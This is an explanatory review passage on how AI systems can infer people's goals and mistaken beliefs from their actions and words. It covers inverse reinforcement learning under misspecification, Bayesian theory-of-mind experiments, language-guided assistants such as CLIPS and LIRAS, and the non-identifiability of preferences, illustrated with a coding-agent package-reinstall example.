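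In the last experiment, 50 participants watched a walker end up at a donut store twice and at the vegetarian café once. The system gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A version of the system that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most. The experiments cannot establish what any walker wanted, because the standard of comparison is other people's guesses, and Evans and colleagues call for a better one. They also point out that a model could predict every cigarette smoked by a daily smoker who wishes to quit and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

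### Wrong beliefs about the controls

Reddy and colleagues study people who are wrong about what their actions do. They first give people tasks with known goals and solve for the beliefs about the effects of actions, $T$, that would make their behavior sensible. They then keep this $T$ fixed and infer what the same people want in tasks where the goal is unknown. The training tasks need to have different goals, because with only one task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did.

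They tested the method on a simulated user moving around a seven-by-seven grid with keys that did not do what the user believed. IRL failed to recover the user's reward function when it used the keys' real effects, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and the reward function at the same time beat chance but did much worse than IRL with the learned beliefs. This fits a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behavior is compatible with any reward function if there are no limits on how the person is assumed to plan.

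The study with real people used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The system used the unassisted rounds to estimate which version of the game's physics would have made the players' moves close to the best ones. The estimated version was slower than the real game, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity. In the assisted rounds, the system worked out where the player expected each key press to send the craft under the imagined physics, then chose the action that would come closest to that result under the real physics.

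With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be chance. A system that overrides key presses to do what the player meant should produce this pattern.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from modeling the players' beliefs, because the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30% and the study had no condition that only slowed the game down. The researchers tested the further step, using a person's beliefs to infer an unknown reward function, only on simulated users.

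### Keeping expectations out of inferred goals

Many systems learn from comparisons. A person sees two short clips of a robot's behavior and picks the better one, and the system infers a reward function from many such choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, ask what people add up when they judge a clip. They compare three answers:

- *Partial return* is the reward earned within the clip, $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$.
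- *Cumulative advantage* adds up how close each step comes to the best available one, $\sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$, where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ assume the best possible behavior afterward.
- *Bootstrapped return* is the reward within the clip plus what the person expects after it ends, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$.

In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Clip A has a penalty of 1 and takes the robot to the left edge. Clip B has a penalty of 2 and brings it closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will pick B, but someone will pick A if they wrongly think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

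Partial return cannot explain the first person's choice, because B yields less total reward within the clip. A system that uses cumulative advantage and knows that the grid does not wrap around will explain the second person's choice by inferring that they place a large reward on the left edge. This is the same error as in the example of the locked café door. With bootstrapped return, $V$ captures the mistaken expectation of reaching the treasure, so the inferred reward $r$ stays correct.

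Marklund and Van Roy prove a theorem to this effect. They assume that some reward function captures what the person wants in the long run, and that the person judges each clip by imagining how it will continue. The person's beliefs about how clips continue may be wrong, but they must stay fixed and imply that the starting point makes no lasting difference. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ fits all of the person's choices, and in every pair that fits, $r$ ranks long-run outcomes as the person does.

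The table shows when a system with unlimited comparisons is sure to learn a reward function that matches the person's goals:

| What the person's choices follow | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
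| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is therefore the safest assumption, but it does not help if people with wrong beliefs judge clips by cumulative advantage. The tests used simulated people who were designed to judge clips by bootstrapped return. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The system recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning is faster when both clips in a pair end in the same place, because the person's expectations then cancel out.

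Comparisons between clips have an advantage over the actions IRL usually learns from, because a clip shows results. A man who watches a clip that ends at a locked café door can dislike that result whatever he believed about the opening hours. This works only if the clip shows him what really happened, and Marklund and Van Roy leave aside the case where it doesn't.

### How wrong the model of the person may be

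Each of these repairs adds detail to the model of the person, but no model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate work out how much model error IRL can tolerate when data are unlimited.

Their 2023 paper shows that a system that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error about how the person chooses. A system that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices still identifies the best policies if the real person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. This result doesn't cover the café-goer, because he takes the worse action most often. To rank *all* policies correctly, the Boltzmann system can be wrong only about $\beta$, the person's reliability, and the maximum-entropy model only about the weight it gives to entropy. No standard model tolerates an error about how the person thinks actions work or how steeply they discount the future.

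Skalse and Abate supposed at the time that a nearly correct account of these two things would give a nearly correct reward function. A year later, their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means they have little to do with each other. If the system is wrong by any amount about the discount rate or about how the person thinks actions work, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. Small errors in the observed behavior, such as those from watching only a limited number of choices, can also lead to large errors in the reward.

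A small error in the discount factor can make a system act differently from the person it learned from. Suppose a person can reach a goal directly or through a halfway point, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step. Adding 900 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next step would not change the person's behavior, since $900 - 0.90 \times 1000 = 0$, so no observer could tell the two reward functions apart. But for a system that discounts by 0.89, the same changes add $900 - 0.89 \times 1000 = 10$ to the value of the detour. If it learns the altered reward function, it may take the detour when the person would have gone directly to the goal.

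Their example for beliefs about actions is a slippery floor. The person thinks that trying to step right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions, but the floor is actually dry. One possible reward function gives +1 for any rightward move and −1 for any leftward one. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and +2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On a slippery floor, trying to step right earns an average of 1 under both, since $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$, so a person who believes the floor is slippery will act the same way under either. On the dry floor, a robot maximizing the first reward function would step right, while one maximizing the second would step left.

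These results describe worst cases. The proofs concern guarantees that must hold for every possible reward function, so one counterexample is enough to refute them, and few people want a bonus of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that a system that rules out such rewards in advance might escape some of the results, as long as it does not also rule out the true reward. The closed café case, by contrast, involves an ordinary reward function and a large mistake about what is at the end of the walk.

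### People who are still learning

A real café-goer would find the door locked on his first trip, and his next move would also be evidence. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows in simulations that people who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than people who have finished. In one example, a person chooses between two actions. One usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but sometimes the results switch. If they switch half the time, the choice makes no difference, and an experienced person who chooses at random reveals nothing. A beginner who gets an apple and then tends to repeat the same action reveals a liking for apples. Similarly, a man who finds the café locked and goes back to the noodle shop, when he could have gone home, shows that he prefers noodles to nothing, which the nine-in-ten figure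 could not show.

The system has to account for the fact that the person is learning. Giles and Chan ran a test with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 rounds, a system that treated a learner as experienced assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. A system that modeled the person as learning, but in the wrong way, usually did much better. In one case it assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of wrong settings.

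In 2026, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what a system is guaranteed to learn from someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* first considers a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall against the best option shrinks toward zero over time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a system that assumes the learner's latest choice is the best one will have a total shortfall at most 1 greater than the learner's. But the system is not guaranteed to learn how much the person values anything else. For example, someone who orders noodles every day could be a no-regret learner who likes only noodles or one who likes every dish equally.

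More is possible if the learner is Boltzmann-rational, because such a person keeps choosing the other options now and then. The system can then read values from frequencies. Apart from a constant, its estimate of the reward for option $a$ is

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\right)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of past choices that went to $a$ and $m$ is the number of options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's own estimates improve fast enough, the system's average error also shrinks toward zero, provided that no option becomes vanishingly rare.

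This guarantee depends on the learner's estimates approaching the truth. The café-goer's estimates will, because a locked door is obvious. But a man who wrongly believes that the noodle shop is dirty, and so never goes in, has no chance to learn otherwise. His error does not shrink, and a system that relies on the guarantee will keep interpreting his avoidance as a dislike of noodles.

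## Inferring beliefs and goals together from actions and words

The man who avoids the noodle shop behaves the same whether he dislikes noodles or believes the shop is dirty, so a system has to infer his goals and beliefs together. *Bayesian theory of mind* does this by starting with a model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions, then using Bayes' rule to infer which combinations could have produced an observed action.

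### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, illustrate the idea with the example of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but the campus has only two parking spots. As he leaves his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

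To reach the same conclusion, a program needs a prior, a planner and Bayes' rule. The prior lists the possible combinations of belief and goal and gives each a probability before the student moves. The planner takes one combination at a time and works out how likely each action would be for a student with that belief and that goal. It assumes that every step costs a little effort, that the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, and that he chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the values he expects given his own beliefs. Bayes' rule then runs the planner backwards:

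$$P(b,g \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b,g)\,P(b,g)$$

Here $b$ is the belief, $g$ the goal and $a$ the action. The sign $\propto$ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Standard IRL uses the same rule without $b$, because its planner works from the facts.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the observer knows that Korean food is the student's second choice and that his favorite is either Lebanese or Mexican. The student believes that one of those two trucks is behind the building. If he expects his favorite there, he walks past the Korean truck 90% of the time; otherwise, he does so 10% of the time. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, he turns back 10% of the time if it is his favorite and 90% of the time if it is not.

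| Favorite | Truck he expects | Prior | Walks past | Turns back | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |

When the student has passed the Korean truck but has not yet seen the far spot, the observer sees a 50% chance that he prefers Mexican food and a 50% chance that he expects the Mexican truck there. But there is already a 90% chance that he expects the food he prefers, because he would be unlikely to walk that far for food he likes less. When he turns back, the probability that he prefers Mexican food rises to 90%, and the probability that he expected the Mexican truck rises to 82%.

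An observer who assumes the student knew the facts has to drop the two rows in which the student expects the Mexican truck. The remaining rows tie at 50%, so the observer learns nothing about the student's taste from the whole walk.

The full model also covers what the person sees. The student starts with a belief $b_0$, makes an observation $o$ in situation $s$, arrives at a new belief $b_1$, and then acts:

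$$P(b_0,b_1,g,o,s \mid a) \;\propto\; \underbrace{P(a \mid b_1,g)}_{\text{planning}}\;\underbrace{P(b_1 \mid b_0,o)}_{\text{updating}}\;\underbrace{P(o \mid s)}_{\text{seeing}}\;\underbrace{P(b_0,g,s)}_{\text{prior}}$$

Because the situation $s$ is among the unknowns, an observer can use someone's behavior to learn about the world. If the student goes behind the building and does not come back, he has probably found a truck he likes better than the Korean one. Similarly, a request to reinstall a package suggests the user has seen an error, even if the agent has not.

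### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, first tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze toward one of three marked places, and paused each animation to ask where the alien was going. In some mazes, the wall across the middle had a gap. When an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for the place just beyond the gap. A planning model accounts for this judgment because an alien with that goal would have taken the shortcut.

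In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien travel to the same place several times and then predicted its route from a new starting point. Some of these aliens kept making a detour through one particular square, like a person who always stops for groceries on the way home.

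The researchers compared several versions of the model with a simple rule that an alien is going wherever its last move pointed. The table gives the correlation of each with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| What the model assumes | Goal during the walk | Goal in hindsight | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
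| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did nearly as well as the best planner in the first two experiments, because most paths headed fairly clearly toward one place. It failed at the few moments when the last move fit two goals equally well, where people rated one goal almost twice as likely as the other because they remembered that the alien had ignored the gap. The rule did much worse in the third experiment, since the last move gives no information about a regular stop.

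However, no single version of the planner explained every experiment best. The version that lets goals change best explained the first two experiments, while the version that allows stops on the way best explained the third. Baker and colleagues call this difference a puzzle in their data. The high correlations therefore depend partly on giving the model the right list of goals for each task.

Every version also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze. If an alien set off toward a gap it wrongly expected to find, such a model would infer that it had changed its mind. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the framework to infer beliefs along with desires, and the food-truck study then tested this joint inference on a larger scale.

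### Results of the food-truck study

In the first food-truck experiment, 16 people watched the student take different paths. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. Baker and colleagues also varied which trucks were present, the shape of the building and where the student started.

In the second experiment, 176 people had to work out from a man's path alone which food cart stood in each of three places. The researchers told them that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. When he looked at the north cart, went to look at the west one, and came back to eat at the north cart, people concluded that the north cart was Burmese and the west cart Afghan. He must have gone looking for his favorite, found it closed and returned.

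The study compared the full model with three alternatives. One assumed that the person knew the facts, and another assumed that walking took no effort. The third left out mental states and predicted ratings directly from features of the movement, such as walking toward a truck.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
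| Person knows the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that equates belief with fact is no use for inferring beliefs, and it also gets desires wrong more often, as in the tie above. The movement features pose a more serious challenge because they matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, which fits the view that apparent mind-reading is a set of learned associations. But the researchers had to fit ten weights to people's ratings to get this result. For the hidden carts, they had to fit 48 new weights, and the features still did much worse. The full model carried over to the new task with the same principles.

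The model's 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. The paths fell into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and returns", and within each type the model's predictions about desires had no clear relation to people's ratings. Its predictions about beliefs were modestly related to people's ratings even within types.

The researchers produced 78 scenarios but analyzed only 73, because the other five did not fit the assumption that the person plans rationally. Baker and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for walking to food, which people and their ancestors have long practiced, but they accept that observers may also apply it to decisions that people make badly. Someone debugging software may well try things in no sensible order, and a model that assumes efficient planning will explain those actions with beliefs and goals the person doesn't have.

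As with the earlier experiments on donut shops and temptation, a high correlation shows only that the model interprets behavior as other people do.

The planner also takes a lot of computation to run. Someone who does not know what is behind a building has to plan for what he might find there, and exact planning of this kind quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. Baker and colleagues used approximate methods, which worked well in their small worlds.

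### How a request becomes evidence

An instruction can replace the action $a$ in Bayes' rule if we can estimate the probability of its words given a belief and a goal. Estimating that probability requires a model of why a speaker would choose those words.

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) built such a model for a person and a robot working together in a maze. The person wants one of four colored gems. Doors may block the way, and each opens only with a key of the same color. For every gem, the program plans the best joint route and picks out the steps worth mentioning to the robot, such as handing over a key, but not ordinary walking. It then uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how probable the person's actual sentence is as a request for those steps.

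A person who wants the blue gem is likely to say "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" if reaching it requires the robot to open a blue door, but a person who wants a gem that stands in the open is unlikely to say this. The language model only scores how likely the wording is for each possible goal, and Bayes' rule converts those scores into probabilities for which gem the person wants.

The researchers tested the model on 20 scenes, with 60 people who saw the instructions and 60 who did not. Its inferences about the goal correlated with people's at 0.96. Instructions led to faster and more confident inferences than movements alone.

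The same reasoning applies when a user tells a coding agent to "reinstall the package". Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the reading that the user wants the program to run and believes the package is missing. It gives the other 0.4 to the reading that the user wants a fresh copy for its own sake.

A user who believes the package is missing might ask for a reinstallation, but might instead paste in the error and ask for a fix, so the probability of the request under this reading is 0.5. A user who wants a fresh copy has little else to ask for, so the probability under that reading is 0.8. The agent can also see the ModuleNotFoundError on the screen. Users who think a package is missing have usually just met this error (0.9), while users who only want a fresh copy usually have not (0.1).

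| Reading | Prior | Request | Error message | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the program to run, believes the package is missing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 89% |
| Wants a fresh copy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 11% |

Given the request alone, the fresh copy is slightly more likely, at 52%. Adding the error message makes it less likely than the alternative. (In the earlier version of this example, the fresh copy started at 10% because the system had already taken the error into account. Here it starts at 40%, and the error alone would lower it to 7%.) Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that, within each reading, seeing the error doesn't change how likely the user is to phrase the request this way. This is a simplification, since a user who sees "module not found" may be especially likely to ask for an installation.

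The agent explained the request by planning from the user's belief that the package is missing and that installing it will make the program run. To help, it has to plan toward the same goal from the facts. The package is on the machine, so the shortest route to a working program is to switch environments. The agent needs both plans because using only the facts would have made the request look odd, and using only the user's belief would have led it to reinstall the package.

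### Helping in a maze and a kitchen

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues made the observer a helper. Their system, CLIPS, acts as a robot that watches a person, hears an instruction, and estimates the probability of each goal. It then takes the action that minimizes the expected cost of reaching the goal.

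In this model the person plans for both partners, so an outside observer can learn about the goal from the robot's movements too. The robot itself must not use its own movements as evidence. If it has stood still so far and treats that as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person has a goal that requires no help, and keep standing still. CLIPS therefore updates its estimate using only the person's words and actions.

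The researchers wrote 30 problems for the maze and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household with tasks such as setting tables and preparing food. Many of the instructions were ambiguous or incomplete. In one maze problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, only one of which is useful for the likely goal. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In a household problem, someone puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and a good helper brings three of each.

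They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the instruction or only the person's actions, with a literal listener that carried out the instruction as efficiently as possible, and with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A hundred people also judged the maze problems. In the table, precision is the share of a helper's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that the helper made.

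| Maze problems | Probability given to true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

Some problems deliberately left the goal ambiguous, so no method could always assign the true goal a probability of 1. In the household setting, CLIPS assigned it an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 using the instruction alone and 0.25 using actions alone. Across both settings, the other methods' plans required 1.18 to 1.58 times as much effort from the person. CLIPS's choices of how to help also closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.96.

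Combining words and actions works so well because each supplies information that the other lacks. The GPT-4V result is less informative, because the researchers gave the model only the last frame of each animation and no examples, and language models have improved a great deal since. The measurements of effort are also limited, since they come from a simulated person who behaved much as CLIPS assumes people do.

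The researchers built much of the system by hand. They wrote the rules of both worlds and the list of possible goals, at most twelve, and decided which actions people would think worth mentioning. For the household, they replaced the planner with a formula they derived for it. The program considers every goal and every possible command in turn, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are many.

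CLIPS does not allow for a speaker who is wrong about the world. Its equations treat the person as planning from the true state of the maze and have no variable for what the person believes. CLIPS can handle an instruction that leaves something out, because the steps that are mentioned still belong to a good plan, but a mistaken instruction can lead it to the wrong goal. Suppose someone wants the blue gem and asks for a red key, wrongly believing that the door in front of the gem is red. No sensible plan for the blue gem, starting from the true maze, includes a red key, so CLIPS would shift its estimate toward some other gem that does need one.

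The same problem would affect the Python request. If the agent replaces the 0.5 with 0.12, the earlier figure for a user who knows the facts, its estimate of the probability that the user wants a working program falls from 89% to 67%. The agent also cannot explain the user's mistake, because it has no way to represent it.

### Judging sentences about beliefs

Some of the same researchers have also used the maze to study beliefs, though with an observer who judges sentences rather than a robot that follows orders. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) hid the keys in boxes, showed 100 people a player moving through the maze, and asked them to rate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". A player who needs a red key but walks straight past box 1 presumably does not believe this.

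The program uses a language model to translate each sentence into logic, infers the player's goal and belief from the movements, and adds up the probability of the cases in which the sentence is true. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.92. A version that modeled the player as simply moving closer to the gem, without fetching keys first, reached a correlation of at most 0.19. The researchers assumed that the player knew where all the keys were and that only the observers did not, so the player had no false beliefs for them to discover.

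Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, removed this assumption. Their player may be ignorant of the boxes' contents or confidently wrong about them, and learns by opening them. Each possible belief is now a set of probabilities over the possible arrangements of keys. If $P_A(\varphi)$ is the probability that player $A$ gives to statement $\varphi$, the model defines

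$$A \text{ believes } \varphi \;\text{ when }\; P_A(\varphi) \ge 0.75, \qquad A \text{ knows } \varphi \;\text{ when }\; P_A(\varphi) \ge 0.75 \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

The thresholds for other words are 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely" and 0.95 for "must". The researchers chose the values that best fitted people's ratings.

These definitions give an exact test for a belief-reality mismatch. The user falsely believes the package is missing if they assign that a probability of at least 0.75 and the package is on the machine. The definitions also separate the agent's uncertainty about the user from the user's own uncertainty. The 89% in the Python example is the agent's confidence in its reading of the user, not the user's confidence that the package is missing. An agent can be nearly certain that a user is unsure, and it would then do better to explain how to check for the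 package than to correct a belief the user does not firmly hold.

To test the model, the researchers asked one group of people to write sentences about what the player believed at the start and end of each scene. Nearly 200 other people rated a selection of these sentences. In one scene, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and comes back toward box 3. At first, people and the model both rate it as plausible that the player thinks box 3 is empty. Both ratings drop sharply when the player comes back. Ratings of "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" drop less, because the player may have believed this at the start or may only have thought box 2 was the better choice.

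The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. When the researchers made it assume that the player's beliefs were always true, the correlation fell to 0.10. GPT-4o's best result was 0.52, which required an image, a written account of the player's moves and examples of people's ratings. It often gave high ratings to sentences that people found implausible. GPT-4o is an older model, so its results are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of 2026 would do. The drop to 0.10 is more informative because the two versions of the researchers' model differ only in whether the player's beliefs can be false.

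A correlation of 0.76 means there is still some disagreement between the model and people. Ying and colleagues suggest that people adjust the meaning of words like "might" to the context, expect someone to have good reasons before saying that person "knows" something, and do not follow every logical consequence as the model does.

The cost of allowing for false beliefs is the number of beliefs to consider. To keep it manageable, the researchers let the player's confidence come only in thirds. With $n$ possible arrangements of the keys, this gives

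$$\binom{n+2}{3}$$

possible beliefs. Ten arrangements give 220 beliefs and a hundred give 171,700, and the program has to combine each of them with every goal and every true arrangement. On an ordinary computer, the easiest scenes in the study had 120 combinations and took a tenth of a second per move. The hardest had more than 5,000 and took 20 seconds. A computer with a few hundred installed packages can be in far more states than a maze with three boxes, so an agent could not list every belief a user might hold about it.

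### Language models that build the model

A language model can do some of the modeling that researchers have been doing by hand. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system in which a language model reads a description of a scene and writes a small program for it. One part of the program describes the objects in the world, the possible actions and their effects. Another describes the person's possible goals and beliefs, how much effort their actions take and what they can see. The language model also turns images of the scene into a list of positions and moves. A general Bayesian engine then infers the person's beliefs and goals.

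They tested it on the food trucks, on an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and on several versions of the maze with keys. Some versions kept the same animation but changed the written rules, so that a door needed two keys, or a key opened a door of another color. A system that had only learned how players usually move would miss the change.

LIRAS matched people's judgments better than the language models that Ying and colleagues asked to reason through the scenes directly, including OpenAI's o3, even though a cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote its programs. When the researchers kept the programs but had the language model estimate the answers itself instead of using the Bayesian engine, the match was significantly worse. This suggests that the language model was better at describing the situation than at weighing the evidence. Newer models may have narrowed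 that gap.

The accuracy of LIRAS depends on the program that the language model writes. LIRAS rejects programs that fail to run and tries again, but a program can run without errors and still misdescribe the scene. The scenes in the study came with complete written rules, which made such mistakes less likely than they would be in ordinary life.

If the language model treats the person as able to see everything relevant, it leaves beliefs out of the program, since they would always match the facts. This saves computation in a maze that is fully in view. But if it likewise treated anyone who can open a terminal as knowing which environment is active, the program could not represent a user who is wrong about that.

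Other systems call the language model at each step of a structured inference instead of having it write a program once. Ying and colleagues tried one of these, AutoToM. It works on text, so they first had a vision model describe each scene in words, but the descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that the inferences were unreliable. This problem would be smaller with a user who types requests and error messages, because the evidence is already text.

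For the Python request, a language model could suggest readings that no programmer had listed, such as that the user thinks the package is installed but damaged, or thinks a colleague has deleted it. This helps when there are too many possibilities to list, but Bayes' rule only divides probability among the readings it is given. If a third reading explained the request and the error as well as the missing package does, with the same product of 0.27, the probability of the missing-package reading would drop from 89% to 47%, but an agent whose language model never suggested the third reading would still put it at 89%.

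## Whether behavior can tell beliefs from wants

A system cannot use Bayes' rule to choose between two readings of a person that explain their behavior equally well. Suppose one man thinks a café is 90% likely to be open, and lunch there is worth 10 to him. The expected value of going is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Another man thinks the café is only 30% likely to be open but values lunch there at 30, so his expected value is also $0.3 \times 30 = 9$. If both choose by expected value, both will turn down a sandwich worth 8 to go to the café, but will accept one worth 10. A system that sees only choices like these cannot tell which man it is watching, no matter how many it records.

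The difference matters when the system tries to help. Suppose it learns that the café is open, but today the only way to get there is a taxi that costs 20 on the same scale. The man who values lunch at 30 gains 10 from the ride, and the man who values it at 10 loses 10.

Two people can even behave alike while wanting opposite things. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, so the better hand wins the money. Calling makes sense if she wants the money and goes by the odds. It makes equal sense if she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning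 cards. In this hand, the reward functions in the two explanations are exact negatives of each other.

Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would first have to show that the quantity it computes represents her chance of winning, which is hard to do for a human brain.

### Any want fits any behavior

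Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the ambiguity has no limit if an observer assumes nothing about how people choose. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into behavior. A person's planner includes their false beliefs and biases as well as their reasoning. (The same definition lets them describe manipulation, as putting someone in situations where their planner serves them badly.) If $p$ is the planner and $R$ the reward function, the person's policy is $p(R)$. The argument runs as follows:

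1. A person's policy $\pi$ comes from some planner applied to some reward function.
2. Watching the person can reveal $\pi$ at most, meaning what they do in every situation.
3. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of the person if $p(R) = \pi$.
4. For any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from it.
5. So every reward function is part of a possible explanation, and behavior alone rules none of them out.

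Steps 1 to 3 set up the problem and generously assume that the observer has the whole policy and perfect knowledge of the environment. Step 4 is the theorem, which can be proved in one line using a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Excluding this planner because it hardly deserves the name requires an assumption about how people choose that the observer did not learn from watching them.

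The theorem would matter less if the strange explanations were hard to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann give three that fit any policy at all. In the table, they are applied to the man who walks to the café:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs $\pi$ | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and walks to the café anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | He wants to take exactly the steps he takes |
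| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | He hates every step he takes and always does what he hates most |

A helper that cannot rule out any reward function also has no safe policy to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about reward signals that may be corrupted. Every policy the helper could follow falls short of the best policy under some reward function, by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

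### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

If a planner and reward function explain a person, a program that produces both needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward function and output $\pi$. So no explanation can be much simpler than $\pi$. Conversely, a program that produces $\pi$ needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

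Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its negative. Let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then plans as $p$ does. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi$$

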